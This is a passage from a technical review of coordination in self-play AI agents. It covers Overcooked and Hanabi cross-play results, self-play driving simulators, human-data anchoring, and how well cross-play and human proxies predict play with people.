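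The experiment may also overstate the role of unfamiliarity. All ten agents practised from the same collection of mid-task situations, which contained traces of habits, such as onions left on a particular counter. This could have nudged the agents towards the same conventions, even though they never trained together.

Still, the result suggests another explanation for earlier successes in Overcooked. Training with a varied pool of partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play, also exposes an agent to unfamiliar situations. An agent that does well after such training may have learned to cope with those situations, such as a misplaced plate, without learning to handle clashing conventions.

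### Kitchens that require a convention

In Overcooked V2, where only one cook can see the recipe, training on a wide range of game states is not enough for agents to coordinate with new partners. The table gives the score with the training partner, then the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Saved situations | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
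| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |

Self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with their own partners but between −81 and 40 with agents from other runs. In recordings of their games, the cook who knew the recipe would signal it by, for example, putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Pairs from different runs scored poorly because the partner responded to such signals by either stalling or repeatedly delivering the wrong dish, which loses points.

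Starting from saved situations helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112, but elsewhere most of the gap remained. Other-play never scored above 62 in cross-play, and Fictitious Co-Play never scored above 46. Fictitious Co-Play agents also scored poorly with copies of themselves, perhaps because a copy is an unfamiliar partner for an agent trained with a fixed pool. Gessler and colleagues add that their pool was small and a larger one might have helped.

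The coding agents GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have since scored at least 130 in cross-play in all six kitchens, so the task can be done. But the researchers designed these kitchens so that private conventions would lower cross-play scores. The scores show how badly a clash of conventions can hurt a team, and give little evidence of how many useful tasks are like this.

### Physics, road rules and local habits

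Driving is a more realistic case, and much of it does not depend on convention. A car travelling at speed v stops in about v²/(2μg), where μ measures the grip of the tyres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h with μ = 0.7, the stopping distance is about 14 metres in both Britain and France. Agents trained in separate runs of a simulator with accurate physics can all learn this same relationship.

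Road rules are conventions, since red could have meant "go" and Britain could have driven on the right. But they are written down, so a designer can look them up and build them into the map or the reward instead of leaving them to emerge from self-play.

Drivers also follow habits that no map records and that vary from place to place. These habits determine who backs up when two cars meet on a street wide enough for one, how small a gap a driver may merge into, and whether to stop for a pedestrian still standing on the pavement. A driver who misjudges them can surprise people without breaking any law.

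### Driving without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for plain self-play. It describes a simulator, Gigaflow, in which a single policy controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians at once. The policy covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days of training, using no recorded human driving.

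They then tested it on three public benchmarks, and it beat programs that specialists had built for each one. On Waymax, which recreates traffic scenes recorded in several American cities, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

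However, the designers gave the policy the rules of the road, so it did not have to discover them. The map marked the direction of every lane, and the nine-part reward included a bonus for driving in that direction and a penalty for crossing the line at a red light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also flipped the training maps at random, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. One of the benchmarks covers Singapore, where people drive on the left, and three American cities where they drive on the right. The side of the road is the textbook example of an arbitrary convention, but it was no obstacle here because the map already specified it.

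The researchers also varied the reward weights from car to car, so some simulated drivers were cautious and a few drove against traffic. Up to 10% braked sharply for no reason, and up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles. Because this training covers many odd situations, it is hard to say how much of the success came from self-play itself.

The tests also didn't involve much negotiation. On two of the benchmarks, a simple program controlled the other vehicles, keeping each a safe distance from the car ahead. The paper's figure of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from a self-play simulation in which the policy drove every vehicle, so it measures how safely the policy drives among copies of itself.

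In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) studied what happens when the reward leaves out a rule. They trained a similar policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. The map marked the lines where drivers on side roads must give way, but the policy received no penalty for crossing them.

The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it should have had priority. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies had found a reliable way to decide who goes first that had almost nothing to do with the lines. A person driving on the main road would expect the other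 car to wait.

The policy was equally unorthodox with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped before the crossing in only 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Driving close behind a pedestrian was safe in training because the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, but a real person might stop or step back.

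These policies were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored well below them on the benchmarks. Larger networks and longer training might well make them better drivers. But extra practice gives them little reason to follow a rule that brings no reward and that copies of the same policy can drive together without. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding rewards for some rules and learning others from human driving, because they have not found a general way to define giving way for a program.

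### Adding a little human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, compared more directly how agents drive with copies of themselves and with people. They trained agents on 200 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 10,000 new ones. In one test the same policy drove every car, and in the other it drove a single car while the rest replayed the recorded human driving.

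The agents earned a point for reaching their destination and nothing for obeying the rules of the road. Some were also penalized for diverging from an anchor policy, which was cloned from just 30 minutes of human driving. The penalty was λ D_KL(τ ‖ π), where τ is the cloned policy and π is the agent's policy. This reverses the order used in piKL, so the penalty is largest when the agent rarely does something that people often do.

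| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% |

Both agents collided more often among people, by about 18 percentage points without the anchor and about 8 with it. These averages combine situations with very different risks. More than 70% of the recorded journeys never crossed another vehicle's path, but in the training scenes where paths did cross, the agent without an anchor collided 40% to 65% of the time.

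Cornelisse and Vinitsky also examined 200 scenes to find out why the anchored agent failed. About 35% of the failures were coordination failures, in which the agent collided with another car because it had not anticipated what a human driver would do. Another 25% came from sharp turns, and 35% from faulty data, such as destinations that no car could reach. This breakdown is based on fewer than 30 failures.

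Two years later, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much faster simulator. Its agents trained for 20 billion steps, compared with 140 million in the earlier study. Agents trained by self-play alone now collided in 1.0% of scenes when driving among copies of themselves and 2.7% when driving among recorded human drivers. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but most of the earlier gap seems to have come from too little training, which can be fixed without human data.

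Human data still reduced collisions. Among recorded drivers, the agent without an anchor caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% with an anchor based on 30 minutes of driving and 0.6% with one based on three hours. Using 30 hours brought no further improvement. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises steeply, also fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

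Much of this improvement probably had little to do with choosing among equally good conventions. The agent without an anchor finished a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored agent. Its position differed from the human driver's by 13.3 metres along the road but only 2.4 metres sideways, so it mostly took the human route at the wrong speed. The reward did not encourage calm driving, so the anchored agent learned it from the human data. A penalty for speeding might have achieved some of the same effect.

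In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored agents still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Some of these were almost unavoidable, because a recorded car cannot brake for an agent in its way. A recorded driver also never hesitates, so this kind of test cannot produce a stand-off where two cars wait for each other.

### When two cars meet on a narrow road

Stand-offs happen in simulators where the other cars react. Sisask and colleagues saw their policy pull out to overtake, meet an oncoming car and brake. The other car braked too, and neither moved again. The policy got stuck on 17% of the routes in one set of benchmarks, although some of those cases were tight turns with no other car involved.

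Hayler and colleagues built a game about a narrow tunnel to isolate this problem of deciding who goes first. They note, without saying how often, that deployed Waymo cars have encountered it. Crash counts would not show the frequency, because two cars that wait for each other do not collide.

London should be a demanding test. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) describes the city as a medieval maze full of cars, buses, cyclists and jaywalkers, where Uber and the British company Wayve have begun testing autonomous cars. But Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. That driver can take over when a street is blocked, so a smooth ride does not show that the software could have managed alone.

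Some companies combine the approaches. PlusAI (2026), which develops driverless lorries, describes its training as self-play "anchored in real miles". A separate safety layer rejects any route proposed by the trained policy that could lead to a collision. This protects against wrong predictions about other drivers, but it cannot determine which of two cautious vehicles should move first.

### A test for a particular task

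A developer can find out how much a given task depends on convention without waiting for a general answer.

1. Train at least ten agents with the same method and different seeds until their self-play scores stop rising. If the scores are still poor, the agents lack skill, and cross-play will not reveal much yet.
2. Pair all the agents with one another and calculate the gap between self-play and cross-play.
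3. Save situations from the mixed games and let each agent continue self-play from them. Give a second group the same amount of extra training from ordinary starting points. If the gap shrinks more in the first group, unfamiliar situations were part of the problem. Using a different collection of situations for each agent makes it less likely that they pick up shared habits.
4. Freeze the agents and measure what it is worth to know a partner's convention in advance.

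For the last step, let π₁, π₂ and so on be the frozen partners. The developer trains a separate best response to each partner and one further agent to play with all of them, then compares the scores:

K = averageⱼ [max J(π, πⱼ)] − max [averageⱼ J(π, πⱼ)].

The first term is the average score of the specialists, which are given their partner's identity in advance. The second is the score of the single agent, which has to work with any of the partners but may learn about its partner as it plays. With perfect training, K cannot be negative.

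In the Button Game, K is 0, because one Bob can do perfectly with every Alice. On the narrow road where drivers can also slow down, suppose half the partners keep left and half keep right. Specialists earn 2 and the single agent earns 1 by slowing down, so K is 1. If the same two drivers meet ten times, specialists earn 20, and the single agent earns 19 by slowing down once and then matching its partner. K is still 1, but that is a twentieth of what the specialists earn.

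If K is close to zero and the gap closes with wider coverage, self-play is good enough for partners of this kind. If K remains large, more practice will not help, and the agent needs information about which convention its partner follows.

If each run has a 10% chance of settling on a different convention, there is about a 35% chance that this convention won't appear in ten runs, but only about a 4% chance that it won't appear in thirty. The developer should also calculate separate scores for situations where partners depend on each other, such as when their paths cross, because easy situations, such as driving on an empty road, can raise the average enough to hide a serious clash.

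All the self-play runs might agree on a habit that no person shares, such as ignoring the lines at a junction, so a developer whose agent will work with people also needs a comparison with human partners. The developer gives one agent a small amount of human data and another extra self-play, and includes the known rules and preferences, such as a sensible speed, in both agents' rewards. If the agent with human data does clearly better, the task depends on habits that self-play did not find. If the two do equally well and both work about as smoothly with people as with their own copies, self-play is enough for that task.

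## Whether coordination among AI agents predicts coordination with people

Researchers mostly judge methods that use no human data by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Hu and colleagues' paper on other-play called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for coordination with people, and Chirra and colleagues note that it is still the field's main measure. Developers can improve a training rule without recruiting anybody if cross-play predicts how agents will do with people. Otherwise, they may only be getting better at making AI agents agree with each other.

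### Early tests with people

Hu and colleagues also tested their agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, without any information about either. The researchers used each shuffled deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time, so neither agent could benefit from easier cards.

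| | Other-play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |

The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two (p = 0.004). These averages include the points teams had when they lost their last life. Under the published rules, such games score zero. The self-play agent could then have averaged at most 3.75, because only three of its games lasted to the end.

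The test is good evidence that other-play helped, but weaker evidence that cross-play predicts success with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs, about a point below the average for other-play agents of the same type. With people, the difference was 6.6 points. Cross-play scores ranked the two agents correctly, but a random ranking of two agents would be correct half the time.

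A 2021 experiment at MIT compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a Hanabi program with handwritten rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each partner, without knowing which was which. The experimenters expected the other-play agent to score higher and people to prefer it, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

People's scores with SmartBot and with the other-play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, and all three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

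The 19 most experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than the ten others did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players expect a hint to have a certain effect, so they may be especially frustrated when a partner ignores one. The experiment shows that people can dislike a partner that helps them score well. It used only one agent of each kind, so it can't show that people generally prefer handwritten programs.

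Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested more directly whether coordination among AI agents predicts coordination with people. They scored several Hanabi agents on measures that need no human players, then had 241 people play with the agents and rate them. The correlations between these measures and the results with people were weak to moderate.

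Siu and colleagues also paired the agents with unrelated AI agents, which is a harder test than pairing runs of the same method. Other-play and Any-Play agents scored highest. Any-Play trains an agent to work with partners whose styles are deliberately varied. But both kinds of agent scored lower with people than off-belief agents did, so an agent that coordinates well with many kinds of AI partner may not be the best partner for a person.

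### Building stand-ins for Hanabi players

Human proxies let different laboratories repeat the same test, which is hard to do with people. But researchers had kept the earlier Hanabi proxies and the data used to build them private, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a shared set in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. These are the AH2AC2 bots from earlier sections, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

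The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live and trained clones on them. When each clone played with copies of itself, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones did so in 76% and 66%.

To make them more reliable, Dizdarević and colleagues continued training them in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. They minimised

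(1 − λ) L_SP + λ D_KL(τ ‖ π),

where L_SP is the usual self-play loss, τ is the clone and π is the proxy. The penalty has the same form as the one in Cornelisse and Vinitsky's driving experiments. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. After this training, the proxies lost all their lives in fewer than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 with their own copies, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21.

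More self-play could have taught the proxies conventions that no person uses, so the researchers checked them in several ways:

- In two-player games that the proxies had not seen in training, the move a person made was the proxy's first choice 63% of the time and among its top four 95% of the time. The clones' first choices were right slightly more often.
- Proxies generally played better with the clones than the clones played with their own copies, which suggests that they still shared the clones' conventions.
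- When a hint was available, people gave one on 47% of turns in two-player games, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
- In one game that the researchers examined move by move, 88% of the proxies' moves followed the conventions of the H-group, the Hanabi community whose guide the coding agents used.

In a separate experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues trained several agents from a new two-player clone, each with a different penalty weight λ. The agent trained without the penalty learned to play well with its own copy but badly with the clone it had started from. It predicted only 33% of people's moves, compared with 67% for the clone. The version of DORA that began from human games had drifted in the same way.

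All these checks compare the proxies with recordings or with programs trained on recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test would be for people to play with the proxies, which they leave for future work.

### How the baselines did

The challenge gives entrants only 3,079 human games to learn from, about 2% of the full collection. Of these, 1,858 are two-player games. The organisers keep the proxies on their own servers, and entrants must register to play 1,000 test games in each format. This makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies instead of to human play in general.

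Dizdarević and colleagues tested existing methods to give future entrants something to beat. These are the main results for two players:

| Method | Human games used | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | open games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
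| Clone with penalised self-play | open games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone alone | open games | 2.12 | 0 |

The best agent had learned without any human games, which supports the view that a good training rule can replace human data, at least when the data are scarce. But an agent trained as a best response to a clone that had learned from the entire collection averaged 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored among themselves. That agent had an advantage, because its clone and the proxies came from the same games.

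Fictitious Co-Play had beaten training with a clone in the Overcooked study with people, but here it scored more than five points lower. Its pool of 144 partners contained four versions of each of 36 self-play agents. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent on this pool, so another run might do somewhat better.

The averages also hide different kinds of failure. Other-play scored at least 19 in half its games but averaged only 13.91 because it lost all its lives in many of the others. A person might find such a partner more frustrating than one that reliably scored 14.

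The clone trained on the open games was the best of these methods at predicting people's moves, but it had the lowest score. The off-belief agent was worse at prediction but scored almost ten times as much. Hanabi partners can make different moves as long as they understand each other's hints and avoid mistakes that end the game, which the small clone couldn't do reliably.

In the three-player game, the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.62 after reading a description of the H-group conventions, higher than any other method limited to the open data. It played only 100 games, and the researchers had no three-player off-belief agent to compare it with.

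### One set of agents, two rankings

Chirra and colleagues tested several reinforcement learning methods in cross-play, with the two-player human-trained bots, and with the Will-Hanabi bot. All of these methods averaged more than 24 points when agents played with their training partners.

| Method | Cross-play score | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
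| High entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High-entropy training raised the cross-play score by almost nine points, nearly to the maximum, but its score with the human-trained bots was two points lower than that of ordinary self-play. This drop could easily be due to chance, since the self-play result has a standard error of 1.54, but a nine-point gain would have been obvious.

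The three methods with the highest cross-play scores rank in the opposite order when paired with the human-trained bots. A developer who used cross-play to choose among them would pick high entropy, which scores eight points less with the bots than level-4 off-belief learning. The coding agents show a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored about five points lower than high entropy in cross-play but almost eight points higher with the bots.

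The two versions of off-belief learning differ by about half a point in cross-play but by almost five points with the human-trained bots. They use different numbers of reasoning levels and different learning algorithms, so we can't tell from the table which difference is responsible.

None of the four methods worked well with the Will-Hanabi bot, even though Dizdarević and colleagues describe all the games that the human-trained bots learned from as following H-group conventions too. But those conventions are a large collection of techniques, and players learn and combine different parts of it. The human-trained bots also take account of a partner's earlier moves, so they may cope better with unusual play than a program that follows written rules.

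### Why separate runs can agree on the wrong convention

A simplified game shows what cross-play can reveal. Suppose two partners get 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 otherwise. Each training run settles on convention i with probability qᵢ, and all people follow convention c. The method's average score with people is then q_c, and its cross-play score is

C = q₁² + q₂² + … ≥ q_c².

If the method averages 0.9 with people, its cross-play score must be at least 0.81. But a method with a perfect cross-play score of 1 can still score 0 with people, because every run may have chosen the same convention while people use a different one. In this game, a high cross-play score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a high score with people.

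High-entropy training is especially likely to produce this kind of agreement, because a large enough entropy bonus tends to lead every run to the same policy. That policy depends on the rules of the game and the size of the bonus, not on how people play.

Off-belief learning has the same limitation in principle, since it is also designed to lead separate training runs to the same policy. Its level-4 agents may have done better with the human-trained bots because they happened to read hints more like human players do. If so, cross-play couldn't have shown that they were the better choice, because it doesn't compare how agents and people read hints.

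Outside the simplified game, high cross-play is not always necessary for coordinating with people. For example, a cautious driving agent that always lets the other car go first on a narrow road might work well with people, who usually go, but two copies of it would wait for each other forever. A low cross-play score is therefore a good reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's agents will fail with people.

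### Limits of proxies and human trials

A human proxy is a more relevant partner than an agent from another training run, but it represents only the people whose play it learned from. The AH2AC2 bots learned from hanab.live players who use H-group conventions, which the board game club members in Hu and colleagues' study may never have read. An agent that doesn't know these conventions could do poorly with the bots but play well with casual players who don't know them either.

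Online records can also leave out games that went badly. Bard and colleagues noticed that online Hanabi players often abandon a game when a perfect score is no longer possible. The two-player games in the AH2AC2 collection average 23.09 points, so the bots were probably trained on few games in which the team was struggling. Games with an unfamiliar partner are likely to go badly, and the bots' behaviour in such games is the least reliable guide to what a person would do.

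Unlike the bots, people also learn from one game to the next. In the MIT experiment, people's scores rose significantly between the first set of three games and the second, even though they played the second set with a different agent. Some of that improvement may have come from practice at Hanabi itself. Carroll and colleagues also suspected that people were adapting to their partners in Overcooked. A proxy may represent a first encounter fairly but exaggerate how much conflicting conventions matter to a pair that plays together for weeks.

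Human trials avoid these problems, but most are too small to detect moderate differences. Hu and colleagues tested each agent with 20 people, which gave standard errors of about 1.2 points. Their trial detected a gap of 6.6 points but could easily have missed a real gap of two. The Diplodocus tournament, with 50 games per agent, had a similar problem.

The choice of players also matters, as does what the trial measures. Experienced players in the MIT experiment strongly disliked the other-play agent. A trial with novices might not have shown this, and a trial that recorded only scores would not have.

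### A study that would settle the matter

In Chirra and colleagues' table, high-entropy agents score slightly higher than level-4 off-belief learning agents in cross-play, but eight points lower when paired with human-trained bots. This is the sharpest disagreement in the table, and a small experiment in which people play with both kinds of agent could resolve it.

Hu and colleagues' standard errors imply that scores in individual games with people have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. With 20 games per agent, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the eight-point gap also appeared in games with people, it would be more than four standard errors. Scoring lost games as zero would make the results more variable, but the gap would still be more than two standard errors even if the standard deviation doubled. Twenty volunteers could therefore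 show which measure is correct for these two methods, with players like them.

Testing whether cross-play generally predicts success with people would take more methods, not just more participants. With four methods, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but with twelve the threshold falls to about 0.58. Each method should also contribute agents from several training runs, so that its result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky run.

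To measure each method's average score with a standard error of half a point, researchers would need about 120 games per method, or 1,440 in total. If each participant played six games, that would take 240 people, about as many as Siu and colleagues recruited. Researchers would actually need somewhat more people, because games by the same person are not independent.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers a useful model for such a study. In its Hanabi experiment, 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The games with another person are an essential baseline, because an average score of 16 with an AI agent could be poor or excellent depending on what two strangers would score together. The paper also develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems and how people perceive the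 team, which researchers could use to measure preference as carefully as score.

The researchers should publish each method's cross-play and proxy scores before any person plays, so that nobody can choose the most favorable measure afterwards. They should recruit both H-group players and people who have never read the guide. Some participants should keep the same partner for all six games, which would show how much of an early problem disappears as people adapt.

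If cross-play predicted the first-game scores of both groups, developers could use it to choose between methods. If the proxies predicted the scores of H-group players but not of the others, developers would need separate proxies for different communities. If an agent's scores improved over six games while its ratings stayed low, people would be learning to work with an agent they would rather not play with.
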